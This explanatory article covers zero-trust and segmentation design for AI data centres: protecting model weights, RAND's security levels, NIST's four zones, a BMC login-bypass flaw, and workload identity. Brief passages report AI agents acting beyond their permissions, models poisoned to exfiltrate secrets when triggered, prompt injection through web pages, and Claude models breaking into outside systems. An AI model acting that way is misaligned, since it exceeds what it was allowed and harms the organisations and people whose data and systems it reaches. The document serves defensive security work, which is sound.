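# Zero-trust networks and segmentation for AI training and inference data centres

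## What an AI cluster is made of, and who attacks it

An AI data centre houses the computers that companies use for training, in which an artificial intelligence model learns from data, and for inference, in which the finished model answers users' requests. A model's weights, a very long list of numbers, store what it has learned, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Thieves and foreign intelligence services have an obvious interest in the weights, and the machines that hold them are on networks that engineers built for speed.

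Segmentation divides a network into parts with controlled crossings, so that an intruder who takes over one machine cannot easily move on to the next (known as lateral movement). A zero-trust network checks each connection against the requester's identity, the state of the device and a policy, and allows none merely because of where it comes from. Both ideas come from general computer security, where they were developed for offices and government agencies, and applying them to AI is recent. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a July draft from the US standards institute NIST, noted that the field still lacked established standards and best practices of its own.

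### The parts of a cluster

An AI data centre runs its jobs on a cluster of thousands of accelerators, chips built for AI computation, connected so closely that they behave like one computer. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Each accelerator has very fast memory in the same package, where the model's weights are stored while a job runs.

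Links such as Nvidia's NVLink join the accelerators within a server or rack into what engineers call the scale-up network. The scale-out network joins servers across racks, over InfiniBand (a networking standard from supercomputing) or specially tuned Ethernet. It relies on remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving the other machine's operating system. Guo and Tomlinson describe networks that scale across tens of thousands of accelerators. A training job can also span more than one building. Microsoft links several sites over dedicated fibre so that they can train a model together.

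A huge and fairly cheap object store holds raw text, images and video, while faster file systems and local disks supply data to the accelerators. The cluster's storage also holds checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model saved regularly so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. A late checkpoint is worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model, and a long training run can leave many of them in storage.

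Outside users reach the cluster through the user-facing network, where an AI gateway receives their requests and routes them to the right servers. Researchers and administrators also log in through this network, and data transfer nodes use it to move datasets in and out.

Staff use a separate management network to power on, update and repair machines. This network connects to the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small processor on each server's motherboard that works independently of the server's operating system. A BMC can change boot settings and install firmware, the built-in software that runs before the operating system starts. An attacker who takes control of a BMC may be able to plant code that survives wiping the disk and reinstalling the operating system.

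### One training step, one inference request

A company training a language model too large for a single chip splits the model across many accelerators and runs several copies of it side by side. At the start of each training step, storage sends each copy a different batch of text, already cut into small units called tokens. Each copy predicts the text, with its accelerators passing intermediate results to one another, mostly over the scale-up network. It then compares its predictions with the real text and computes the gradient, which gives the direction and amount to change every weight.

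The copies then average their gradients in an operation called an all-reduce, which sends a burst of traffic across the scale-out network. Every copy applies the same averaged change to its weights, so the copies stay identical. The next step can't begin until this is done, so every machine has to wait for the slowest one.

An inference request takes another route, starting at the gateway, which checks the customer's credentials and usage limits and may screen the text for attacks. The gateway then passes the request to a server whose accelerators already have the weights in memory. The accelerators process the question and store intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache, so they don't have to repeat the work. Then they produce the answer one token at a time, reading the weights and the cache again for each. Sometimes the system also fetches documents from a database outside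 the data centre before it answers. The reply goes back through the gateway, which often logs both the question and the answer.

A training cluster can in principle run for weeks without public traffic, but an inference cluster has to serve public users, and it holds a complete copy of the model's weights a few network hops away from those users.

### What there is to steal or damage

Model weights are usually the first asset to protect because, as the research organisation RAND explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), they combine everything expensive about a model. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it, which RAND estimated at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. RAND also counted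 at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently, citing models from Meta and Mistral. The defender's one natural advantage is that a frontier model's weights run to terabytes, so a copy takes time to move.

Research code and know-how are far less bulky. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers the techniques that make models better or cheaper. According to the report, such techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Some of them can be explained in a short conversation. Stolen weights give a thief one working model straight away, whereas a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the chips and the engineers.

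RAND pointed out that developers scrape or buy much of their training data, so they never had exclusive control of it. Guo and Tomlinson put more emphasis on the cost of collecting good data and on tampering, because someone who alters the data can spoil a model trained on it. Customer data enters the cluster as prompts, uploaded files and the databases that a model consults, and some of it stays in accelerator memory while the model answers.

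The remaining target is computing time, which an intruder can steal by running their own jobs, or waste. Guo and Tomlinson describe attackers who flood an inference service with requests designed to need heavy computation, and others who attack the power and cooling. They also cite research on quieter sabotage, in which attackers corrupted GPU memory and badly reduced a model's accuracy. Hardware in these buildings fails daily, sometimes hourly, and defective chips occasionally return wrong results without warning, so staff could easily mistake deliberate damage for another fault.

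### The attackers

Outside thieves often start by exploiting ordinary weaknesses. RAND describes how the breach of LastPass, a password manager company, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, even though a fix had been available for more than two years. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged that even the least capable attackers could use exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and simple deception.

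RAND's experts agreed that insiders, who already have a badge and an account, were a major source of risk, but disagreed about what to do. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts the number of people who can access them to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or not worth the drawbacks.

Another customer on shared hardware can also attack without breaking in, because cloud operators rent out accelerators, sometimes a fraction of one at a time. A tenant may try to escape from its own virtual machine into the host beneath it. Even without escaping, a tenant can find remnants of the previous tenant's data in an accelerator's memory if the operator fails to clear it between jobs.

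State services can do all of this. They also hold stocks of zero-days, which are software flaws the maker does not yet know about. They can tamper with equipment before delivery, bribe or threaten staff, and wait for years. RAND's list of 38 ways to reach the weights includes armed break-in and military takeover.

The newest kind of attacker is an AI model acting outside its permissions. Companies now run agents, which are models that execute commands and use tools on their own, and Guo and Tomlinson count them among the insiders. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access to a company's code might show users material they have no clearance to see. They also raise the possibility that someone poisons a model's training data so that the model, once in service, collects secrets and sends them out when triggered. An agent may also misbehave because of an instruction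 hidden in a web page or a flaw in its training. These cases look alike on the network, where a legitimate account makes requests that nobody intended.

### RAND's five levels

Calling a system "secure" means little without saying which attackers it can withstand. RAND's 2024 report therefore sorts attacking operations into five classes by their people, time and money, and defines a security level (SL) for each.

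| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person with some limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with far less money but real access |
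| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion, with state infrastructure built up over decades |

RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5 than for the lower levels. Systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" their attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. Its experts broadly agreed on the two lowest levels but diverged widely on the two highest. Some believed the SL3 measures would hold against anyone, and others believed no system could ever seriously hinder the most capable states. The higher levels are best read as informed judgement, because nobody has measured them.

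The scale has not changed since. A June 2024 revision corrected formatting and added acknowledgments and some appendix material. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the attacker classes and levels unchanged and added a parallel scale for research know-how. They use WSL for weights and ISL for insights, and a company might reasonably aim for WSL4 while leaving its know-how at ISL2. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard of March 2026, takes its name from the top level of the original scale.

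Two of the attackers above are hard to place on the scale. A hostile co-tenant could belong to any class, depending on who funds it. A misbehaving model has an insider's access, but budget and headcount don't apply to it.

### Zero trust, and one stolen password

The standard account of zero trust is NIST's Special Publication 800-207, by Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*. The idea is older than the document. The Jericho Forum was already arguing in 2004 against reliance on a single line of defence around a large network, and John Kindervag later coined the term at the research firm Forrester. Rose and colleagues ask designers to assume that an attacker is already inside, and to treat the company's own network as no more trustworthy than anyone else's. In paraphrase, their seven tenets are:

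1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource to protect.
2. The organisation secures all communication, wherever on the network it begins.
3. It grants access to one resource at a time, for one session.
4. A policy settles each request, using current facts about the requester, the device and the circumstances.
5. The organisation monitors the condition of all its devices.
6. It authenticates and authorises before it allows access, and keeps doing so.
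7. It collects as much information as it can about devices, network and traffic, and uses this to improve its security.

Two components put the tenets into practice. The policy decision point decides whether to allow a connection. The policy enforcement point sits in the connection's path and lets it through or blocks it. *Zero Trust Architecture*, by the security vendor ColorTokens, explains that the enforcement point is often split between software on the laptop or server requesting the connection and a gateway in front of the resource.

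A stolen password shows how zero trust differs from a guarded perimeter. Suppose a researcher at an AI company types her password into a fake login page. In the perimeter design, the thief uses it to log in to the company's remote-access service and from then on counts as an internal user. The thief finds an unpatched file server, takes an administrator's credentials from it and reaches the storage system, which holds the model checkpoints and accepts requests from any internal address. Rose and colleagues write that once attackers are past a perimeter, their further movement is "unhindered".

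With zero trust, the thief enters the same password, and the enforcement point refers the request to the decision point. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023), a preliminary draft that later versions have replaced, lists what the decision can take into account: the requester's identity and role, the health and credentials of the device, the sensitivity of the resource, the location, and whether the behaviour fits the user's habits. The decision point refuses the request because it doesn't recognise the thief's laptop, even though the password is correct. A more skilled thief who takes control of the researcher's own laptop can get in and reach her documents. But the file server and the checkpoint store each require a fresh decision. If her role does not cover them, the thief gets no further, and the logs record the unusual refusals.

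This comparison is a little unfair to perimeters, since a competent one would also require a second factor besides the password (RAND expects that even at SL1) and would keep out less skilled thieves. The two designs differ mainly in what happens after someone gets in. Zero trust is also limited, because if the researcher's job gives her access to the weights, whoever controls her laptop and her account has it too. Rose and colleagues list stolen credentials, insiders and subversion of the decision process among the threats to such a design. Whether zero trust still prevents theft of the model after one component is compromised depends on the component, so Guo and Tomlinson go too far when they write that it does. RAND asks for a more mature form of zero trust at each level from SL1 to SL4, but always as one of many measures.

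### Thousands of machines in one job

Rose and colleagues had an ordinary enterprise in mind, where a person opens a document and a check can acceptably take a fraction of a second. A training job is very different, as a hypothetical cluster with round numbers shows. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. If each copy is spread over 1,000 accelerators and the job runs 20 copies, it uses 20,000 accelerators, each with 2 gigabytes of gradients. In a common method of averaging gradients, each of *N* participants sends 2(*N* − 1)/*N* times the size of its share. With 20 copies, that is 2 × 19/20 × 2, or 3.8 gigabytes per accelerator and 76 terabytes across the cluster, in every step. An intruder who copied the entire model from one part of the cluster to another would add less than 3% to the traffic of one step.

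An ordinary firewall cannot inspect a flow like this without slowing it down, and a delay at one server delays all 20,000 accelerators because every copy of the model waits for the averaged gradient. RDMA also makes defence harder because it bypasses the operating system, where a server's own firewall normally runs. The machines in the job also keep changing, as broken ones drop out and replacements have to join quickly.

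The practical solution is to check each machine when it joins the job and then let the members exchange data freely. This creates what zero-trust designers call an implicit trust zone, a region where everything that has passed an initial check is trusted by default. *Zero Trust Theory*, a guide from the training company Training Camp, treats it as the most important theoretical concept in zero trust. In an office, the aim is to shrink each zone to a single resource, but in a training cluster the zone can include every accelerator in the job, each of which holds part of the weights.

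## Dividing the data centre into zones

If every accelerator in a training job has to trust all the others, most of the protection has to come from the boundaries around the job. NIST's scheme for drawing those boundaries comes from supercomputing, where laboratories have long run big shared clusters. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) divides a supercomputer into four zones by function. People log in through the access zone, jobs run in the computing zone, the data storage zone holds the files, and administrators run the machine from the management zone. Guo and Tomlinson's July 2026 draft keeps the same four zones for AI data centres and describes how each one changes.

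The supercomputer guide, SP 800-223, is final, but it calls itself a conceptual guide, not a checklist. Its companion, SP 800-234 (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to a checklist. It adapts 60 requirements from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, to supercomputers. NIST published the final version in May 2026. SP 800-234 builds on the catalogue's moderate baseline, which NIST intends for systems whose compromise would do serious but not catastrophic damage, so a company worried about foreign intelligence services would have to add further controls.

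The AI document, SP 800-239, is still a draft. NIST took comments on Guo and Tomlinson's text until 25 September 2026, and there was no sign of a revised version in early October, so the details may change. Private companies don't have to follow it, but the law firm Wiley, in *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* (2026), expects that parts of a final version could appear in contracts, as happened with SP 800-53. The draft covers only the computing environment, and NIST is addressing the building, power and cooling separately.

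### The access zone

A supercomputer's access zone consists mainly of login servers, where researchers type commands and submit jobs, and data transfer nodes. It is the only zone that connects directly to outside networks. Users have accounts, and Guo and colleagues call a second login factor a proven protection. They also point out that researchers sharing a login server can see one another's commands. These servers work much like office servers, so ordinary security products can protect them.

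The gateway in an AI company's access zone has to accept text from anyone with an account. Guo and Tomlinson note that the usual permission checks are often inadequate for this. A web shop's software can check whether a customer may open a particular order, but users can ask for anything in a prompt, in any words, so the gateway has no fixed list of functions to check the request against. It therefore needs extra safeguards, such as filters for sensitive material.

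Some thefts use only permitted requests. In a distillation attack, someone sends a model a very large number of questions and trains a cheaper imitation on the answers. A network boundary can't stop this, because the gateway is meant to answer questions. Guo and Tomlinson recommend searching the gateway's logs for suspicious patterns.

Supercomputing laboratories often put their data transfer nodes in a lightly filtered area called a ScienceDMZ, because an ordinary firewall would slow down large transfers. This is reasonable for data a laboratory wants to share, such as telescope images, but it is a poor arrangement when the storage behind the nodes also holds model weights. Guo and Tomlinson call monitoring and logging at these nodes essential, and mention that high-security sites can also limit the transfer rate.

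When an agent inside the data centre calls a model, its request may go through a gateway in the computing zone rather than one at the edge. The internal gateway needs just as much monitoring.

### The computing zone

The computing zone prepares training data, trains models and answers users' requests. Datasets and model files enter from storage, and prompts enter from the gateway. Checkpoints, answers and logs leave. In a supercomputer, this zone mostly runs jobs for researchers, who submit their work and collect the results later. An inference service, by contrast, has to stay available all day and accept short pieces of text from people its operator knows little about.

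The software is different too. Many AI clusters use Kubernetes, a system from cloud computing that starts and manages containers. A container packages a program with the libraries it needs and runs it in its own space, but it shares the core of the operating system, the kernel, with other containers on the same host. A flaw in the kernel can let a malicious program break out of its container into the host. Guo and colleagues note that containers can hide vulnerable software from audit tools, but that a well-configured container also restricts a program to the files, network connections and system calls it needs.

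Isolating jobs from each other helps less when the malicious code is part of the job. Guo and Tomlinson cite the December 2022 attack on PyTorch, a widely used software library for AI training, in which attackers slipped in a malicious component named torchtriton. Code that arrives this way starts inside the zone with all the job's permissions, so what the job's servers can contact matters a great deal.

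When a job ends, the next user should get a clean machine. Guo and colleagues suggest resetting the GPUs, rebooting the server and checking its firmware and critical files. They acknowledge that this competes with keeping the machines busy, and an idle AI accelerator is expensive.

Training across several sites also extends the computing zone over long-distance cables, where an attacker might intercept or alter the traffic. Guo and Tomlinson write that linking sites requires a company to expose its internal networks to public infrastructure. This seems too strong, because their own example, Microsoft, uses dedicated fibre. But even dedicated fibre runs through unguarded places.

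Rented machines also create what has been called a three-way trust dilemma. Customers want to keep their data private, the model's owner wants to protect the weights, and the operator has to guard against malicious code from tenants. Zones mostly help the operator, who sets them and can change them, so they give the model's owner little protection against the operator's administrators.

For AI, the most serious gap in the four-zone scheme is that training and inference share the computing zone. A company could follow the scheme and still put the servers that process prompts from outside users on the same network as the servers that train its next model. Guo and Tomlinson don't recommend this, but they don't separate the two either, so the company has to divide the zone itself.

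### The data storage zone

Supercomputers keep their working data in a parallel file system, which spreads files over many servers so that thousands of machines can read them at once. Most of these file systems leave access control to the operating systems of the machines that connect to them. Anyone with full control of one connected machine can therefore pose as any user. Guo and colleagues warn that a rogue machine could control all the data in the file system and perhaps gain privileges in other zones.

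They advise operators not to connect the file system to machines outside its security boundary unless the protocol itself properly authenticates users. They also recommend encrypting each user's or group's files separately, so that even an administrator can't read them without the key.

If research and training servers share one file system, an intruder who takes over a research server may be able to read the model checkpoints without contacting a training server. Splitting the computing zone therefore does little to prevent model theft unless the company also splits the storage.

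The object stores that hold raw data have only two basic operations, storing an object and fetching it. They commonly check credentials on every request, so they suit zero trust better than parallel file systems, which companies still use for work that needs speed.

An AI storage zone also exchanges more data with the outside, because it takes in new training data and may send models to other organisations. The documents a model retrieves while answering are often on the company's ordinary business network or in a public cloud. Guo and Tomlinson route external datasets through the access zone and want companies to set separate security requirements for raw data, intermediate data and weights.

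Guo and colleagues note that malware scanners built for single computers can't keep up with a petabyte of files, and that scanning slows down running jobs. They suggest scanning each file as it is written and running batch scans later.

### The management zone

Administrators use the management zone to install software, schedule jobs, manage accounts and collect logs. Ordinary users have no reason to log in to it. Other machines may send logs to its servers and request basic services from them, such as the time or another machine's address. The management zone sends commands and software to every other zone.

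Guo and colleagues describe management networks that have no route outside the supercomputer. Administrators can enter through a bastion host, which is a hardened server that controls access, or through an encrypted connection with its own login. Often only an even smaller group can use the system that configures every machine.

Administrators commonly log in to the access zone first and continue from there. This is convenient, but the login servers face outside networks, and an intruder who controls one can wait for an administrator to connect through it. A separate encrypted connection avoids this risk. Administrator access is sensitive by either route, because full control of one compute server may, depending on the configuration, give full control of every machine in the cluster.

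The management zone has more to monitor in an AI data centre. Guo and Tomlinson connect it to a security operations centre, whose staff and tools look for unusual access to data and models and unusual traffic between machines. NIST may add material on events in a model's life cycle to its guidance on logs, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Guo and Tomlinson also want a person to approve critical actions, such as putting a new model into service.

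### Beneath the operating system

The management network needs stricter separation than any other part of the data centre because it connects to the servers' baseboard management controllers (BMCs), which run beneath the operating system. Most antivirus programs and host firewalls run inside the operating system, so they can't detect what a BMC does. Administrators can use a BMC to install a different operating system, so an attacker who controls one can replace the operating system and those defences with it. An open management network can therefore give an intruder a way into every server in the cluster.

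Guo and Tomlinson cite Nvidia's research on BMC weaknesses, including leaked credentials, remote access through insecure interfaces and ways to move from the BMC into the server. They discuss the risk only in general terms, but a case from 2025 is well documented.

In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, BMC software from the firm AMI that several server makers build into their products. The flaw, CVE-2024-54085, received the maximum severity score of 10. The software skipped the login for requests that seemed to come from the server's own internal interface, and zero trust is meant to avoid this kind of trust based on location. It identified the source of a request by a header that the sender could forge, so an attacker who could reach the BMC over the network could take it over without a password, then install malicious firmware or even damage the hardware.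 The affected machines included HPE's Cray XD670, a server built for AI accelerators. In June the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers have already exploited.

AMI released a patch in March 2025, but each server maker had to build it into its own firmware update, and operators then had to take machines out of service to install that update. Until they did, their main defence was to keep attackers away from the BMC.

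A separate management network protects baseboard management controllers (BMCs) well against outsiders. It protects them less well against an intruder who already controls a server. Eclypsium found that one BMC flaw could be exploited from the server itself as well as over the network. From that BMC, the intruder could try to attack others, unless the operator also blocks BMCs from contacting each other.

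Cloud companies that rent out whole servers have a similar worry, because a tenant has full control of the machine and might plant code in its firmware for the next tenant to inherit. Guo and Tomlinson recommend a hardware root of trust for these servers, a component that nobody can alter and that verifies software before it runs.

### Which connections to allow

Neither NIST document gives a full list of the connections allowed between the four zones. Guo and colleagues strongly recommend separate physical networks for management, high-speed computing and users, each with its own address range and connected only to the machines that need it. This makes traffic easier to monitor and gives administrators another way in when one network fails.

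The table below shows an example of stricter rules for a company that trains and serves its own models. The computing zone is split into training, inference and research, and the storage is split to match. Replies may return along a permitted connection, but the network refuses any connection between these parts that the table doesn't list.

| Who opens the connection | To what | Permitted traffic | Main restriction |
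|---|---|---|---|
| Outside users | AI gateway | Requests to a model | No direct path to inference servers |
| AI gateway | Inference servers | Screened requests | No path to training, research or checkpoints |
| Inference servers | Released-model store | Reading approved models | No writing |
| Inference servers | Document databases | Searches needed for an answer | Approved databases only |
| Data transfer nodes | Training-data store | Writing new datasets after a scan | No access to weights |
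| Training servers | Training-data store | Reading datasets | No writing |
| Training servers | Checkpoint store | Reading and writing this job's checkpoints | No access to other jobs' checkpoints |
| Researchers, through a login server | Research servers | Code and commands | Second login factor |
| Research servers | Research store | Code, small models and data samples | No access to the checkpoint store |
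| Research servers | Job scheduler | Submitting training jobs | No login to training servers |
| Release service | Checkpoint store and released-model store | Copying a finished model | A person approves each copy |
| Management servers | All servers | Starting jobs, updates and repairs | Administrators and the scheduler only |
| Management servers | BMCs | Power commands and firmware | Management network only |
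| All servers | Logging and time servers | Logs and requests for basic services | No commands or logins |
| BMCs | Other BMCs | None | No exceptions |

With these rules, a new model can reach the inference servers only through the release service. An intruder who takes over the gateway can query the model but can't fetch its files. An intruder who takes over an inference server is much better placed to steal the weights, because the server holds them in memory and has to send answers out. In that case, limiting outgoing data matters more than the zones do.

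The rule for the job scheduler protects the weights less than it appears to, because a training job is a program. A researcher who may submit one can run code on the training servers that hold the weights without logging in to them. The company would need to review that code before it runs, or at least restrict what a job can read and where it can send its results.

Research is the hardest part to separate. Researchers test unfinished models and study their internal workings, and some of this work needs the actual weights. A company will probably have to make exceptions, for instance by running an experiment inside the training segment and returning only the results. Each exception gives an intruder another route to try. The rules also depend on the company knowing who or what is making each connection, so every program needs an identity, as well as every person.

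### Counting the paths between 1,024 servers

Segmentation reduces the number of servers that each server can reach. On a flat network, which has no internal boundaries, each of 1,024 servers can open a connection to the 1,023 others. That makes 1,024 × 1,023, or 1,047,552, pairs, counting A to B and B to A separately. If the operator splits the servers into 16 groups of 64 and allows no connections between groups, each server can reach only 63 others. The total falls to 1,024 × 63, or 64,512, about 6% of the original. Dividing a large network into *g* equal, isolated groups leaves roughly 1/*g* of the pairs.

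Real networks do worse than this, because the groups usually share some services. If all 16 groups can reach one storage server, and that server can open connections back to them, an intruder who takes it over can cross from any group to any other in two steps. The count also doesn't account for what each server holds, and an intruder who gets into the group with the weights can reach them without entering the other 15.

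If the company runs one training job on all 1,024 servers, the 16 groups have to merge, and all 1,047,552 pairs of servers can connect again. Training software generally expects any server in the job to be able to reach any other, partly because the servers' roles change when a machine fails. The operator can still use partitions on the fast network to keep other jobs away from this one, but these servers no longer run any other jobs.

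The operator can still keep a boundary around the job, though, for example by separating the BMCs from the servers. If all 1,024 BMCs were on the same flat network as the servers, the 2,048 devices would form 4,192,256 ordered pairs, of which 3,144,704 would involve at least one BMC. If the operator moves the BMCs to a separate network where only two management servers can contact them, only 2,048 paths lead to the BMCs. This doesn't slow the training job, because gradients never pass through a BMC. Even a job that fills the whole cluster needs only its data, its checkpoint store and a few management services from outside, so the operator can block every other connection.

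## Identity and permission for every connection

A rule such as "inference servers may read released models" describes roles, but a network packet carries only an address. Traditional firewalls therefore use addresses to represent roles. This works badly in a cluster where programs move between machines, because an address that belonged to an inference server in the morning may belong to a researcher's experiment by the afternoon. Zero-trust systems instead rely on an identity that each program or person can prove.

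### An inference server loads its weights

Engineers call a program's provable identity its workload identity. The main open standard for it is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone). A SPIFFE name consists of a trust domain, such as a company's production systems, and a path, such as "inference/chat-model". The program proves its identity with a short-lived credential, usually a certificate signed by the company's own certificate authority. If the program moves to another machine, it keeps its name and gets a new certificate.

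Google built a comparable system, BeyondProd, for its own data centres, and Google Cloud describes it in a document last updated in May 2024. When an operator adds a server to an inference cluster built this way, the server must show as it starts that it is running approved software. The check covers the signatures on the boot firmware, the BMC's software and the operating system kernel, and on many machines a security chip supports it. The server can decrypt its machine credential only if the check succeeds.

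The scheduler then assigns the inference program to the server. Google's scheduler, Borg, sends the server a credential for the program over a channel that depends on the machine credential, so a machine that failed the boot check can't receive one. Another check at deployment confirms that a second engineer reviewed the code and that dedicated build machines produced the program from it. With SPIFFE, a certificate often lasts about an hour, and software on the server renews it automatically.

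The program now connects to the store of released models using mutual TLS. TLS is the protocol that protects ordinary web browsing, where the browser checks the website's certificate but the website rarely checks one from the browser. In mutual TLS, both sides present certificates, and each signs part of the exchange with a private key it never sends, so a thief who copies only the certificate can't produce the signature. The two sides also agree on keys to encrypt everything that follows.

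The store has now identified the program, but the program still needs permission to read the weights. CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025) has a policy decision point decide whether to grant it and record the decision before the enforcement point acts. For this server, the rule might permit "inference/chat-model" to read only the current version of that model. If the program requests another model or tries to write to the store, the enforcement point blocks the request.

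The log entry should contain the program's name, the machine, the file, the rule that applied and the outcome. An inference server normally reads its weights when it starts, so a second full read in the middle of the day is worth investigating.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can reuse a stolen one, but they do little against fast bulk copying. A two-terabyte model takes about 27 minutes to read over a 10-gigabit connection, well within the life of a one-hour credential, and servers in these clusters often have faster links. An intruder who controls the server can also wait for the next renewal.

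When a server acts for a user, the system it calls needs to check the user's identity as well as the server's. An inference server may search private documents for thousands of customers, and a database that checked only the server's identity would let it read any customer's files at any time. Google issues a short-lived ticket for each logged-in user, and the service handling the user's request forwards the ticket with the request. The storage service checks that the calling service has a valid certificate, that it may make this kind of request, that the ticket is valid and that the user may see the data. When a request passes through a chain of services, each one repeats these checks.

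### Default deny in Kubernetes

In Kubernetes, containers run in groups called pods, and by default every pod can connect to every other. Pods are assigned to named sections of the cluster called namespaces. An operator can block connections by default with a network policy that selects every pod in a namespace and lists no permitted connections, then add policies for the connections to allow. If the inference server and the store are in separate namespaces that both deny by default, one policy must allow the connection out of the server's pod and another must allow it into the store's. Operators also have to permit name lookups, or almost everything in the namespace stops working.

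Kubernetes stores these policies but relies on a separate network plugin to enforce them. On a cluster without a suitable plugin, Kubernetes still accepts the policies, but they have no effect. Standard policies also cover only a pod's main network interface, while RDMA traffic commonly uses another one, so a default-deny policy can leave the cluster's fastest network open.

A network policy can allow a connection to the model store, but it can't limit that connection to reading. To do that, companies use a service mesh, a layer of small proxy programs that run beside the workloads or on each host. The proxies handle mutual TLS and check and record individual requests, so developers don't have to build these functions into each program. Google Cloud's *BeyondProd* suggests Istio, an open-source mesh, for companies that want to imitate the design it describes. But the proxy usually runs on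 the same host as the program it protects, so an intruder with full control of that host can use the proxy's keys.

Kubernetes has a separate set of permissions, called role-based access control, for commands to Kubernetes itself, such as starting a pod or reading a stored password. A strict network policy gives little protection if an intruder has permission to delete it.

### A researcher asks for a checkpoint

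The researcher who typed her password into a fake login page earlier now needs to study a checkpoint. Her company-managed laptop proves its identity and reports whether its software is up to date. She also touches a hardware security key. The key signs a challenge tied to the genuine site's address, so a signature made for a fake login page doesn't work on the real one.

Logging in does not give a user access to model weights. To get access, the user requests one checkpoint for a few hours and gives a reason, and a colleague has to approve the request. *Micro-Segment the Metal* (Balaban, 2025), a guide to zero trust on physical servers, describes a broker that then issues a short-lived certificate for the specific task and records the session. Because nobody keeps a permanent login key, an attacker can't steal one from an old laptop.

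Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in a May 2025 report on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections that any employee who needs access to model weights must use a physical key, give a justification and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. Because a second person must authorise each request, an attacker who takes over one account still has to deceive or compromise someone else.

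Approval by a second person works best when that person can see what they are approving. A colleague can judge a request to "run this evaluation on this checkpoint and return the scores", provided the system then permits only that operation. A request for "access to checkpoint storage until tomorrow" could cover almost anything. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe approving access for a limited time, which is weaker because malware already on the researcher's laptop can wait for the approval and use the same session.

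In 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excluded "sophisticated" insiders from the threats it covered. It defined them as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access. This includes everyone who goes through the two-person procedure. The procedure may well deter them, but Anthropic didn't claim that it would stop them.

When thousands of inference servers load weights automatically, nobody approves each request. Instead, a second person has to approve any change to the program that has permission to load the weights, or to the rule that grants that permission.

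### What the developers have disclosed

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) is the company's most detailed public account of these controls, though it is more than two years old. It describes research clusters that run on Microsoft's Azure cloud and are managed with Kubernetes. Role-based permissions limit what each job can do, and further rules, applied before a container starts, restrict its privileges and network access. For some riskier tasks, OpenAI used gVisor, a Google tool that reduces a container's contact with the host by handling most of the container's operating-system requests itself.

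OpenAI's internal service AccessManager sent requests for access to the people named in a policy. Access to storage that held weights required several approvals, and the permissions expired. OpenAI also had GPT-4 suggest narrower roles to staff, and people checked its suggestions. OpenAI introduced its list of protections for weights with "may include", so the list doesn't firmly commit the company to any of them.

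Little more recent information about OpenAI is available. Cisco (2026) wrote in June that OpenAI had chosen Isovalent, a network-security product built on Cilium, which can enforce Kubernetes policies inside the Linux kernel. Cisco owns Isovalent, so it has an interest in advertising OpenAI as a customer.

Google describes its mechanisms in more detail but is less specific about AI. Its worked examples involve user data and code changes, and Google Cloud notes that not every part of its infrastructure uses every component. BeyondProd shows that identity checks can work at great scale, since Borg starts several billion containers a week, but this does not show how far the same protection covers Google's model weights.

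Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, published in February 2025, relies largely on the general security services of Amazon's cloud, such as isolated private networks and logging.

Anthropic has published the most recent details. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, commits the company to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections but gives no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes a hardening effort that began in April. The company cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data, and began requiring internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate. That suggests some of these services had previously accepted connections without such a check,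 although Anthropic had been publishing security commitments for almost three years.

As of May 2026, Anthropic aimed in its Frontier Safety Roadmap to finish broadly hardening its internal systems by July 2027 and to have central records of all critical development work by January 2027. These are public goals rather than firm commitments, and the company has redacted some of the details.

Outsiders have confirmed little of this in public. OpenAI wrote that a leading security consultancy had tested its research environment by attacking it, but didn't name the firm or give the findings. Anthropic has certifications that required audits, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. Such audits compare a company's controls with a general standard, so they can't establish whether the controls would stop a capable criminal group from stealing the weights. Outside auditors also suggested improvements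 to Anthropic's early ASL-3 design. Anthropic plans an independent review with the research organisation METR as well, but it concerns incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems, not access to weights.

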